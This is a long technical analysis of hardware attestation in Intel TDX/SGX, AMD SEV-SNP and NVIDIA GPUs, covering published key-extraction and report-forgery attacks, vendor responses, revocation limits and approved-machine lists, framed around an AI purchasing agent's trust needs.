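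| Secret Network | A private key read directly from the network's own enclave | The master key that protects all its contracts |
| A confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 server | Observation of the memory traffic | A signing key belonging to software inside the VM |

The researchers got the Secret Network result without using the PCK. Even if Intel had protected its own signing enclaves perfectly, an attacker could have taken the application's secrets from memory.

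### What TEE.fail showed on AMD

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* correctly reports that the attack can extract keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, but the keys were of different kinds. On AMD, the researchers took a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a confidential VM. The attack worked even with AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature on, because the feature stops the cloud provider's software from reading the VM's encrypted memory but does not protect the wires between the processor and the memory.

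Chuang and colleagues do not describe taking AMD's Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) or forging an SEV-SNP attestation report. The VCEK signs these reports and is specific to a chip and its firmware version. An AMD customer could therefore still use attestation to learn which software had started. But if that software was an agent with a wallet, someone with access to the memory could steal the wallet key and sign payments elsewhere.

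### DDRop: a genuine signature on a false measurement

In September 2026 another group obtained a false TDX report without stealing a key (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Their device makes a server's memory discard selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Intel's and AMD's server memory encryption keeps data confidential but does not check that it is the latest version. *DDRop*, the group's paper, lists $159 in parts for the device, excluding assembly labour and research and development.

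The researchers used this weakness to replace the launch measurement of a VM they controlled with that of a legitimate workload. The TDX module then put the false measurement into a valid report, which had a genuine signature from the right machine but the wrong description of the VM's software.

Intel offers a stronger memory setting called cryptographic integrity on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. In its response to WireTap and to Battering RAM, another attack on DDR4 servers, Intel (2025) recommended this setting as additional protection against Battering RAM's method. The setting does not stop DDRop from forging the measurement of an attacker's own VM, but it does block a second DDRop attack that works under TDX's default setting. That attack switches another customer's VM into debug mode, which lets the cloud provider's software copy the VM's memory while the VM's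 attestation status stays the same.

DDRop also interferes with confidential VMs on AMD servers, but the researchers report forged attestation only on TDX. They describe it as the first attack of its kind to both read data from an up-to-date TDX system and break its integrity, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

A DDRop attacker is more limited than someone with a stolen PCK, who can forge reports anywhere without further access to the server. The DDRop attacker must control the server's software and leave the device installed, and can produce false reports only from that server. However, DDRop is probably harder to notice while it is running. It uses a small board that takes minutes to install and runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down.

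The difference also matters for Intel's plan to replace the two SGX enclaves in TDX's signing chain with DICE. The change would remove the place where TEE.fail obtained the PCK, but the new signing key would need protection from the same kind of observation. The change alone would not stop DDRop's forgery, because the TDX module would still sign a measurement that the attacker had changed.

### Gemini Lake: a key shared across a product family

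The second case from 2026 involved much cheaper processors. On 31 March a researcher affiliated with the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced that he had extracted the "Global Wrapping Key" from a computer with an Intel Gemini Lake processor. Intel sold Gemini Lake chips under the Pentium Silver and Celeron names. Each chip stores its own SGX key in encrypted form, and the wrapping key decrypts it.

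A researcher from the same company had claimed in August 2024 to have extracted an SGX root provisioning key. Heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX* explains that, according to older Intel documents, Intel generates that key separately for each processor, so extracting one compromises only that chip. Extracting a wrapping key shared by a whole processor family is more serious, because it removes a layer of protection from every chip in the family. An attacker would presumably still need to obtain the encrypted key of each chip they wanted to impersonate.

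Intel (2026) replied on 8 April that the work extended older research and relied on flaws the company had already fixed, some dating to 2017. The researcher had physical access to machines that lacked current patches and that their manufacturers had not locked as Intel recommends. Intel says the problem affects only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, and does not affect TDX. Intel (2024) had made the same points about outdated and badly configured machines in its answer to the earlier claim.

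This answer is reasonable for owners who want to protect their own computers, since they can install the patches. It is less useful to a remote verifier, because the owner may be the attacker and can choose a badly configured machine. Few people would run an important agent on a Celeron, but an attacker could use one to send reports to a service that accepts them from any SGX machine.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

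Intel and AMD say that their server TEEs were never meant to withstand attacks like WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel cites a paper it published in 2021, which explained that its server memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and no protection against that attacker altering or replaying data. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, a public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list of affected products and keeps the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason.

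The vendors have been consistent and published these limits before the attacks, but many customers buy TEEs for a purpose that the exclusion defeats. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it. That separation fails if the party running the chip can open the case and take its keys. Chuang and colleagues criticize actual deployments on the same grounds, noting that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator and that some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid report join from anywhere.

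Marketing has added to the confusion. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes a critic who says customers struggle to know what they are getting when they buy confidential computing in the cloud. It also collects broad statements about TEEs from cloud providers, AI companies, blockchain platforms and chipmakers.

How much the exclusion matters depends on where the server is. The Ritual engineer points out that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, and that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable facilities. Someone installing an interposer there would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a live server and retrieve the data, and other people would probably notice. The vendors' position is defensible for a customer who already trusts one of these companies to guard its buildings.

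It is much harder to defend when the server belongs to a stranger, who may have a soldering iron and plenty of time. Large data centres have some exposure too. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government-compelled access as ways to get a device into a server. A DDRop attacker needs only one short visit and can do the rest through software.

The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have received an attestation report that passed every check.

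Intel advises relying parties to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. It suggests that platform owners can help by showing which machines' certificates they hold. The attestation report covers none of this, so a customer who follows Intel's advice needs a custody endorsement, a signed statement of who physically controls a machine and where it is kept.

### What revocation can do after a theft

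Intel revoked at least one key the researchers had taken. As part of TEE.fail, they built a bot that created fake reports with a genuine Intel attestation key. Intel then updated its revocation lists and told users on its support forum to download a copy issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. Verifiers using the new lists should reject the bot's reports. The notice does not mention the keys from WireTap.

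The update came 12 days after the researchers made TEE.fail public. Because verifiers may keep a list for 30 days, a broker that downloaded one on the morning of 9 November could have accepted the bot's reports until early December. Intel warned of a similar problem in the verification tool the researchers supplied with the bot. The tool includes an old copy of the list, so it still accepts the fake reports.

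The researchers made this revocation easy by publishing their forgeries. Anyone who knows that a report is forged can tell Intel which certificate to revoke, because the report normally contains it. A criminal would use a stolen key sparingly and secretly, which would make the forgeries harder to discover.

#### Thefts that nobody notices

As Keysight points out, a verifier cannot tell from a report whether a thief signed it. Intel can revoke only keys that it knows or suspects are stolen.

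A thief could also take the key months or years before the current owner installs the processor, for example if the processor is second-hand. Elod raises this problem in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, and asks whether the owner could make the machine trustworthy again by inspecting it and then locking it away. Locking it away would prevent a later theft, but it would not stop someone from using a key they had already copied.

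Resetting the machine's SGX identity would help more. The Ritual engineer describes a factory reset that gives the platform a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply. Cautious owners could perform this reset on every server they buy. The relying party would have to require the new identity, because Intel's certificate for the old key would remain valid until Intel revoked it.

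Ordinary updates also limit how long a stolen PCK is useful, because the thief's copy stays at the old patch level. After the next TCB recovery that covers the processor, reports signed with the stolen key should get the label OutOfDate. A strict broker will then reject them, though a broker that uses Intel's default data may take 12 months to do so. But a thief who still has access to the server can update it and steal the new key.

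None of these measures can recover a secret that a broker has already released. The company in the purchasing example would have to cancel the payment credential, which is fairly simple. Secret Network would have to replace the master key protecting its contracts, and anyone who had copied the old key could still read any encrypted data they had saved.

#### Keys shared by a whole family

Revoking certificates one at a time is a poor response to a leaked family key, because Intel cannot know which chips an attacker will impersonate. Intel can instead change its attestation data for the entire family. After the Gemini Lake disclosure, it said it would update the certification service to point to an existing security advisory for those processors.

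Intel is stricter with products that have reached the end of their servicing lifetime, which it says no longer receive any positive attestation result, such as UpToDate. Verifiers on default settings may not receive this change until later. Downgrading a whole product family also means that honest owners can no longer prove their machines are sound. Intel can probably accept that for an old line of inexpensive PC chips.

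#### Flaws that firmware cannot fix

*SGX.fail*, an earlier study of attacks on SGX, describes SGX as the only TEE with a way to limit the damage after a compromise, through microcode updates and TCB recovery. This process left a gap in which machines with known flaws still passed attestation.

Secret Network was exposed during that gap. Anyone could register a node for less than a dollar, and researchers with a vulnerable processor extracted the network's seed, which could decrypt any transaction. Before Intel's TCB recovery, the network blocked all new registrations by revoking its own access key to Intel's attestation service, then admitted only processor types without the flaw. After the recovery, it accepted only patched server hardware. This was sensible at the time, but it left the network relying on the server version of SGX, whose weaker memory encryption WireTap later exploited.

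TCB recovery eventually closes such a gap if a patch exists, but there is none for TEE.fail. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors through microcode, so the weakness will remain for as long as those processors are in use. Intel could mark every Xeon generation on which it has confirmed TEE.fail as untrustworthy, but that would also cut off customers whose servers are in well-guarded buildings. The label UpToDate therefore means that a server has Intel's fixes, but not that it can resist someone who opens the case.

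DDRop also makes revocation less effective. Intel can revoke the certificate of a server caught producing false measurements, but the attacker can move the $159 device to another server and continue. The memory encryption does not check that data is current, and firmware could not easily add that check, though it might block the forgery that the researchers demonstrated.

### The move to approved lists

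The WireTap researchers advised networks to stop accepting anyone with a valid attestation report as a trusted node. Most of the affected networks followed this advice in some form. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveys the published responses and finds that every network either already restricted who could run a machine or added restrictions afterwards.

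Networks have done this in two ways. Some accept only machines in approved clouds or locations. Others list individual processors that they know to be in a safe place and refuse secrets to the rest. Chuang and colleagues describe this second approach as the more restrictive. Secret Network now uses a mixture. Machines hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud can join without manual approval, because Azure signs a statement that they run there. Other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a network vote. Secret Network, Phala and several others are also involved in Proof of Cloud, a registry of where machines are kept.

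BuilderNet had less to change because it already restricted participation and checked network addresses. Projects that relied entirely on someone else's verifier were more exposed. Automata, a company that checks Intel reports on blockchains, accepted a forged report on its test network. ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, was also vulnerable because it used Automata's service.

A list of approved individual processors makes a key stolen from a random server much less useful. Without such a list, an attacker can buy any accepted Intel server, extract its PCK at home and impersonate an uncompromised machine. If the verifier uses a list, the attacker needs a key from a listed machine, which may be in a guarded building. The list does not help if someone extracted the key before the machine was listed, or if an insider later installs a device like DDRop. Whoever maintains the list must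 therefore also find out where each machine has been and who has access to it now.

The networks also gave up the open membership they valued. Attestation had let strangers contribute machines without anyone's permission, but now an administrator, a cloud provider or a vote decides who may join. The purchasing company would lose less, since it never wanted strangers to run its agent, but a list of individual processors would be awkward to maintain. Cloud customers usually do not choose their physical server, and the start-up's virtual machine may restart on a different one. The company would find it easier to accept any server the cloud provider vouches for, but it would then be trusting the provider's staff, buildings and signing keys along with Intel's.

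## AMD: the extraction of a chip's root secret

The start-up behind the purchasing agent could stop relying on Intel's attestation keys by renting an AMD server. AMD's certificate chain is shorter than Intel's, and the TEE.fail researchers did not report extracting AMD's own signing key. But in 2026 two other researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which an older AMD server chip computes all its signing keys. Anyone with that secret can sign attestation reports as that chip and claim any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released, so no firmware update can make the chip's reports trustworthy again.

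### The chain and the service that issues certificates

Every AMD server chip contains a small separate processor, the AMD Secure Processor. It runs AMD's firmware, creates the encryption keys for confidential VMs and signs their attestation reports with the VCEK. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), explains that the server's main cores cannot read the Secure Processor's internal state, whatever privileges the operator has. A broker that receives a report must check three signatures, one for each key in the chain.

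| Key | How many exist | What it signs | How long its certificate lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Root Key (ARK) | One per product line | The intermediate key's certificate | 25 years |
| AMD SEV Key (ASK), the intermediate key | One per product line | VCEK certificates | 25 years |
| VCEK | One per chip and firmware version | Attestation reports | 7 years |

Intel has a single root for all its machines, whereas AMD has separate roots for Milan (the EPYC 7003 series), Genoa (9004) and Turin (9005). The smaller Siena line (8004) shares Genoa's root. Somebody who stole the Milan root key could certify imaginary Milan chips but not Genoa or Turin ones.

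AMD's Key Distribution Service (KDS) issues VCEK certificates. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a request contains the product name, the chip's identifier and the version number of each firmware component. The service generates the certificate on request and does not store it. AMD must therefore be able to work out the public key of any chip at any firmware version, which means it keeps the chip's secret or something equivalent.

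IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes the KDS as one global service at a single address. Attestation can continue during an outage because cloud providers and brokers can save certificates in advance and use them for up to seven years.

Besides certificates, the KDS supplies a revocation list for each product line, but it has no equivalent of Intel's TCB data. AMD instead publishes minimum version numbers in its security bulletins, and each relying party has to copy them into its own policy. A broker whose policy hasn't changed since 2024 will still accept 2024 firmware.

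### The fixed key that AMD abandoned

AMD made the signing key depend on the firmware version because its first design, which did not do this, had failed. SEV and SEV-ES, the predecessors of SEV-SNP, signed reports with a Chip Endorsement Key that stayed the same for the chip's life. The firmware version was only a field in the report.

In 2019 Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed that an operator could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to run code on the Secure Processor, and copy the chip's key. With the key, the operator could sign reports listing any firmware version. Updating the firmware did not fix the problem, because the new firmware used the same key.

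The 2019 paper was *Insecure Until Proven Updated*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), which reports the new result, explains that AMD responded by introducing the VCEK with SEV-SNP. An operator can still install old firmware on a chip, but the chip then computes the old version's key, and a broker can reject reports signed with it.

### Deriving a key for each version

AMD permanently stores a secret 256-bit number, the root seed, in each chip during manufacture. The chip turns this into a different seed for each firmware version by repeatedly applying a hash function H. H is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it.

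In a simplified scheme with one piece of firmware and versions numbered 0 to 255, the rules are:

- seed(255) = root
- seed(i − 1) = H(seed(i))

The seed for version v is therefore the root hashed 255 − v times.

| Firmware version | Seed |
|---|---|
| 255 | The root itself |
| 5 | The root hashed 250 times |
| 4 | The root hashed 251 times |
| 3 | The root hashed 252 times |

When the server starts, boot code built into the chip reads the firmware's version number and hashes the root a number of times that depends on the version. It then blocks further reads of the root until the next power cycle and passes the resulting seed to the firmware. Version 4 receives the root hashed 251 times. It can compute the seed for version 3 by hashing its own seed once more, but to compute the seed for version 5 it would have to run H backwards.

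An attacker who takes complete control of version 4 can therefore copy everything it holds but still cannot sign as version 5. Once version 5 fixes the flaw and brokers require it, the copied seed is useless. AMD deliberately lets newer versions compute older seeds, so that an updated machine can produce reports under an earlier version. This is harmless because such a report only understates the machine's security.

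The scheme does not protect against an attacker who has the root secret. Hashing the secret 250 times gives the seed for version 5, and hashing it 55 times gives the seed for version 200. Each seed yields the signing key that the genuine chip would use at that version, and the KDS gives the matching certificate to anyone who asks. AMD's specification says that customers can fetch certificates for versions above the current one to smooth later upgrades, but it also lists an error for version numbers above the latest.

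The real scheme on Milan repeats this chain for three components: the bootloader that starts the Secure Processor, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode. Each has its own version number. If the bootloader is at version 4, the built-in boot code computes seed(4), puts a string of zeros in front of it, hashes the combination and gives the bootloader the result as the starting point for the SEV firmware's chain. It also passes on seed(3), for reports under earlier versions. If the SEV firmware is at version 24, the bootloader hashes its starting point 231 times, and so on up to the microcode. The zeros ensure that a seed from one chain is never also a seed from another.

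Each layer's secret is derived from the previous one, so an attacker who has the root secret can compute the key for every combination of versions. With only a bootloader seed, the attacker can compute keys for all SEV firmware and microcode versions, but only in combination with that bootloader version or an older one.

### What the researchers obtained on Milan

Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor. The first stage of their attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the Secure Processor under old firmware, and the second, BadFuse, recovers the seed. They could then forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. They have published the code.

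An attacker needs administrator control of the server and the ability to replace the firmware on its motherboard. A cloud provider has both through its ordinary remote-management tools, without opening the case. AMD does not claim that SEV-SNP resists physical attacks, but it explicitly treats the operator's software and BIOS as hostile, so this attack is one that SEV-SNP is supposed to resist. Other researchers had already extracted such seeds in 2021, from chips up to and including Milan's generation, by disturbing the processor's voltage, but AMD could class that as a physical attack.

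The researchers tested only one processor model on one type of motherboard. Every chip has its own seed, so an attacker must repeat the work for each chip they want to impersonate. MilanLaunchy also fails on Genoa and Turin, where AMD added a check to firmware loading. Shen and Qin did not test whether the seed on those newer chips is safer from someone who gets code onto the Secure Processor another way.

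A dishonest operator could deceive a broker that accepts any Milan server by extracting the seed from just one machine, switching that machine off, and forging its reports on an ordinary computer, as with a stolen Intel PCK. The root seed is more useful to a thief than a PCK, which is tied to one patch level, because the seed also works for every later version.

AMD is also less able than Intel to revoke a single chip. Standard revocation lists identify certificates by serial number, and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. AMD's list can revoke the intermediate key, and with it the whole product line, but there does not appear to be a way to revoke just one processor. AMD could stop issuing certificates for a compromised chip, but a thief would presumably have saved some, and they are valid for seven years.

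Some cloud providers sign attestation reports with a VLEK, a key of their own that AMD lets them load onto the chip. Shen and Qin point out that the VCEK protects the VLEK while it is being loaded, so the VLEK is no safer than the VCEK.

### AMD's reply and the old firmware

AMD has responded to the two stages separately. Its notice of 12 May, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), calls the first stage a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. It states that MilanLaunchy is "not possible on modern firmware", starting with the MilanPI 1.0.0.3 package. The notice does not mention the extraction of the root seed.

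The researchers reported the second stage to AMD on 8 April, and their paper reproduces the answer they received three weeks later. AMD's internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". The reasoning was that BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which depends on a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

AMD is right about MilanLaunchy when that attack is considered alone. The 2021 update raised the bootloader's version number, and Shen and Qin agree that this was effective. An attacker who rolled back to the old bootloader could run code on the Secure Processor, but received only the old version's seed and could not compute a newer one.

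That defence works only while the root stays secret, and BadFuse extracts the root. An attacker can still use the old bootloader because it carries a genuine AMD signature, and Milan's built-in boot code, which AMD cannot change after manufacture, cannot refuse old versions. A dishonest operator can reinstall the 2021 firmware, extract the seed, and put the current firmware back. AMD's answer therefore has the same weakness as Intel's on Gemini Lake. BadFuse does need an earlier attack, as AMD says, but this requirement gives little protection because the operator can carry out that attack at any time.

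Shen and Qin propose several repairs. One is to mix a hash of the actual firmware into the key derivation, as DICE does. AMD could then no longer sign under earlier versions or ship several builds with one version number. Most of the proposals would change the silicon or the built-in boot code, so they can't be applied to Milan servers already in use.

AMD did act on a related report that it considered out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, credits Shen with reporting another way to run code on the Secure Processor, using physical access. AMD had already released fixes for Milan, Genoa, Siena and Turin as an additional precaution. According to the server maker Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026), an attacker could expose the flaw again by reverting to firmware that predates a 2024 patch. Old firmware is therefore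 a concern on newer chips too. AMD did not raise Milan's bootloader version number with this fix, so a relying party has to look for a separate flag in the attestation report.

### Flaws that new firmware can repair

Most flaws that researchers have found in SEV-SNP do not expose the root seed. A fix with a higher version number can work as AMD intended for those flaws.

Researchers at Google found that AMD's processors did not properly verify microcode signatures. The flaw, called EntrySign, let a server's administrator load altered microcode and break the protection of confidential VMs. AMD sent fixes for Milan and Genoa to server makers in December 2024 and disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025. AMD also raised the SEV firmware version number on those chips so that customers can confirm the repair from the attestation report.

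Fabricked attacked attestation more directly. When SEV-SNP starts, the Secure Processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory and who may change it. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that a malicious BIOS could divert these entries before they reached memory. The operator could then rewrite the table and the Secure Processor's private record of each VM.

The researchers, who work at ETH Zurich, used this in two ways on a Turin processor:

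- They started a legitimate VM, copied its measurement, and put it into the record of a malicious VM. The Secure Processor then signed a report with the wrong measurement. This worked every time.
- They switched a running VM into debug mode after it had passed attestation, which let the operator read and change its memory. Each try had a 50 percent chance of success and the VM could not detect failures, so they simply repeated it. Over 1,006 experiments, the attack took an average of 1.59 milliseconds.

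The first of these resembles DDRop's forgery on Intel but needs no device in the server. The table lists the SEV firmware version that a broker should require for each flaw, with AMD's hexadecimal notation in brackets. The numbers for Fabricked come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026).

| Processors | Minimum for EntrySign | Minimum for Fabricked |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | 24 (0x18) | 29 (0x1D), and mitigation bit 4 |
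| Genoa | 23 (0x17) | 28 (0x1C) |
| Turin | No attestation number listed; SEV firmware release 1.55.59 | 5 (0x5) |

The mitigation bit is a flag for one particular fix. AMD also lists minimum microcode versions for EntrySign, which a careful broker would enforce separately.

If an operator reinstalls vulnerable firmware on a Genoa server to carry out the Fabricked attack, the Secure Processor will sign the false measurement with the key for version 27 or lower. A broker that requires version 28 will reject the report, and the operator cannot compute the newer key without the chip's root secret. The same rule does not stop an attacker who has the leaked root of a Milan chip, because that attacker can write version 29 into the report, set the mitigation bit and sign with the correct key.

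Even when the scheme works, customers depend on AMD's timing and bulletins. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD released the fixes in November and December but did not publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026. The researchers point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can install the patch, even though the technology is supposed to protect customers from those providers.

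XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026), the researchers' summary of their second attack, reports forged attestation on both Genoa and Turin processors, again with software alone. AMD (2026) warns that one of the underlying flaws could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor. That bulletin originally listed attestation values for the fixes, but AMD removed them on 24 September without giving a reason, leaving customers with no published value to check for these fixes. The fixes arrived in the same firmware packages as those for Fabricked, so requiring Fabricked's minimum values probably excludes most unpatched servers. It may not exclude all of them, because an operator can load newer SEV firmware without installing the rest of the package.

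The most recent attack, Mior, was still only partly fixed in early December 2026. Like Fabricked, it corrupts the memory-ownership table during start-up, but it uses a different method that the Fabricked fix does not block. XCA's *Mior* (2026) lists forged attestation reports among its results. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers tested it on a Turin chip and think that Milan and Genoa may be vulnerable too. AMD lists SEV firmware for Mior dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. Until providers install that platform firmware, a broker that enforces every Fabricked minimum can still accept a server on which Mior works.

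### Refusing, selecting or accepting Milan servers

No Milan firmware version solves the root-seed problem, so a relying party has to decide whether to accept Milan chips at all, and from whom.

Refusing the whole Milan generation is technically easy because AMD gives each product line its own root. A broker can delete the Milan root certificate and continue to accept Genoa and Turin. Honest operators with Milan servers can then no longer attest to the customer, and the start-up may have to pay for newer hardware. For a customer who uses attestation because it does not trust the operator, refusing Milan is the only choice that removes the known attack, although someone might still extract a seed from a newer chip.

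Each VCEK certificate contains the chip's identifier, which makes it possible to approve individual chips. Blockchain networks adopted similar lists after WireTap and TEE.fail, but approval gives weaker protection against this attack, because guards and locked cabinets that prevent physical tampering do not stop an administrator from replacing the firmware over the network. Whoever approves a Milan chip must therefore trust everyone who has ever had administrative control of it, including any previous owners. The chip also cannot get a new seed, whereas an Intel server can get a new SGX identity through a factory reset.

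A list like this makes most sense for a company that buys new servers, installs them itself and controls their firmware from the first day. Because such a company is the operator, it already trusts the operator and uses confidential VMs mainly as an extra barrier against intruders.

Accepting the risk can also be reasonable. The attack requires control of the host and its firmware, which another customer renting space on the same server should not have. Someone who trusts a large cloud provider's administrators and mainly wants protection from other tenants therefore loses fairly little. The purchasing company, however, wants proof that the start-up and its cloud provider have not tampered with the agent. If it has to use a Milan server for a while, it could issue a payment credential with a low spending limit and cancel it when the agent moves to newer hardware. That limits the loss if the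 report is false, but it would not help with a secret that the company cannot cancel, such as a customer database.

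## NVIDIA: GPU attestation through the vendor's own services

The purchasing agent's language model will probably run on an NVIDIA GPU, whether the start-up rents an Intel or an AMD server. The processor's attestation report does not cover that GPU. The GPU holds the model and the user's prompt unencrypted in its memory while it computes, and they reach it over PCIe, a connection the server's operator can tap. A counterfeit GPU, or a real one with altered firmware, could leak everything the agent reads even if the VM had passed every check. The broker therefore needs a second report, from the GPU itself, unless the agent calls a model hosted elsewhere.

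### From the GPU's identity key to a verdict

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how attestation works on an H100 from NVIDIA's open-source code, its patents and their own experiments. NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a hardware secret and measurements of its firmware, much as in the DICE scheme. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier then works through five steps:

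1. **Certificate chain.** The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies those for its attestation key and its identity key, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the three above them, ending at NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces that root with its own stored copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.
2. **Certificate status.** The verifier asks NVIDIA's online status service whether the certificates are still valid. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) and answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
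3. **Report.** The GPU signs a report with 64 measurement records and the version numbers of its driver and its VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
4. **Reference values.** The verifier uses those version numbers to fetch two signed files from NVIDIA's manifest service, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA calls them Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). The verifier checks their signatures and certificates too.
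5. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with the values the manifests allow. If they match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, and it begins to accept work.

A customer can leave the evaluation to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which returns the verdict as a signed token. NVIDIA runs NRAS inside an attested enclave in the cloud. The enclave appears to be Amazon's, since NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists an error code for failing to fetch a "Nitro Attestation Document". A customer using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU in Google's cloud may therefore also depend on Amazon's cloud being online.

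NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies it, writes its firmware, publishes the list of acceptable firmware and often decides whether the GPU passes attestation. This arrangement is good at detecting firmware changes made by an operator, which is the threat most customers have in mind. It cannot detect a flaw or back door in firmware that NVIDIA has signed and listed, because the verifier only compares the report from NVIDIA's GPU with NVIDIA's own list.

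NVIDIA can also withdraw a product through the same services. According to the troubleshooting guide, owners must switch to another version if NVIDIA has revoked their driver or VBIOS manifest, and should replace the GPU if its certificate is revoked. A verifier that checks the current status detects a revocation at once, whereas Intel's default data can lag a year behind a disclosed flaw. Faster detection is better for security but gives operators less time to react.

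### The driver that the report does not measure

NVIDIA's "driver" manifest does not cover the whole driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a developer reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module. According to the reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The developer also asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU, but the reply gave no method.

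The gap matters because the driver negotiates the keys that encrypt traffic between the VM and the GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys even while the GPU's report correctly showed approved firmware. The VM's boot process therefore has to include the driver in the measurements that the processor signs, for example by using a disk image whose contents the VM checks as it reads them. GPU attestation is reliable only if the processor's attestation is reliable and covers the driver as well as the agent's code.

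### Local verification

NVIDIA (2025) lists three ways to check a GPU: NRAS, a local verifier, and customer-managed attestation with Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of NVIDIA's data on the customer's premises.

| | NRAS | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the GPU's report | NVIDIA | The customer, with NVIDIA's software | The customer, with NVIDIA's software |
| What a check fetches from NVIDIA | A signed verdict | Manifests and certificate status | Nothing, while the copies are current |
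| What the customer must arrange first | An account and a key | An account and a key | A subscription and an agreement with NVIDIA |

NVIDIA states its preference in the title *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The label is fair if the alternative is a verifier inside the VM being checked, since a compromised VM could falsely report success. It is less convincing if the company runs the verifier on its own broker, where the start-up cannot interfere. In that case, the broker makes the decision and needs only data from NVIDIA.

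The local verifier still depends on NVIDIA for that data. On a machine with no internet access, the standard check fails when it tries to fetch the manifests or the certificate status. The customer can save manifests in advance and give the verifier a path to the files. Saved manifests stay accurate because the correct hash for a given firmware version never changes, but NVIDIA may revoke a manifest or let its certificate expire.

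Certificate status goes out of date much sooner. The sample response in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, compared with 30 days for Intel's revocation lists. A customer who carries fresh data to an isolated network once a week would have to accept expired responses on most days, and could trust a revoked GPU for up to a week. Connecting the network more often would fix this but defeat the purpose of isolating it.

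NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends Trust Outpost for such isolated systems and for organisations with strict rules on where data may go. Trust Outpost automates the copying, but it cannot detect a revocation that NVIDIA published after the last update.

NVIDIA has also relaxed its rules on cached attestation data. Under its earlier terms, NVIDIA (2025) required a firm that cached this data for its users to refresh it every 24 hours or tell them it was stale. The current terms drop that limit and instead require the firm to publish how often it caches, warn that NVIDIA may update the data more often, and promptly pass on any revocation. The purchasing company would have to read the start-up's documentation to find out how old the cached data might be.

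### What NVIDIA can observe

NVIDIA's privacy notice for NRAS says the company collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. The current terms also list service metadata, attestation data, telemetry from NVIDIA's software, and the name and email address on the account. NVIDIA can therefore work out which customer checked which GPU, when, and from which network. If the start-up verifies a GPU whenever it launches an agent, the pattern of requests would also show how fast its business is growing.

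The GPU's report covers only firmware and configuration, so NVIDIA does not learn the prompts, the model or the agent's code this way. NVIDIA promises to delete the data once it no longer needs it for the service, security or troubleshooting, but gives no fixed period. The terms list a GPU's "device unique identity key pair" among the things NVIDIA may collect. This is probably loose drafting, since a key pair includes the private key, and Gu and colleagues say that only a security processor inside the GPU can access that key.

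Local verification reveals less to NVIDIA. A manifest request contains a product name and a firmware version that thousands of GPUs may share. A certificate status request reveals more because it contains serial numbers, including one for a certificate that belongs to a single GPU. With a cache, NVIDIA would see the cache's updates instead of every check. Using Intel's verifier does not hide the GPU from NVIDIA, because Intel forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS.

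### Access and licence terms

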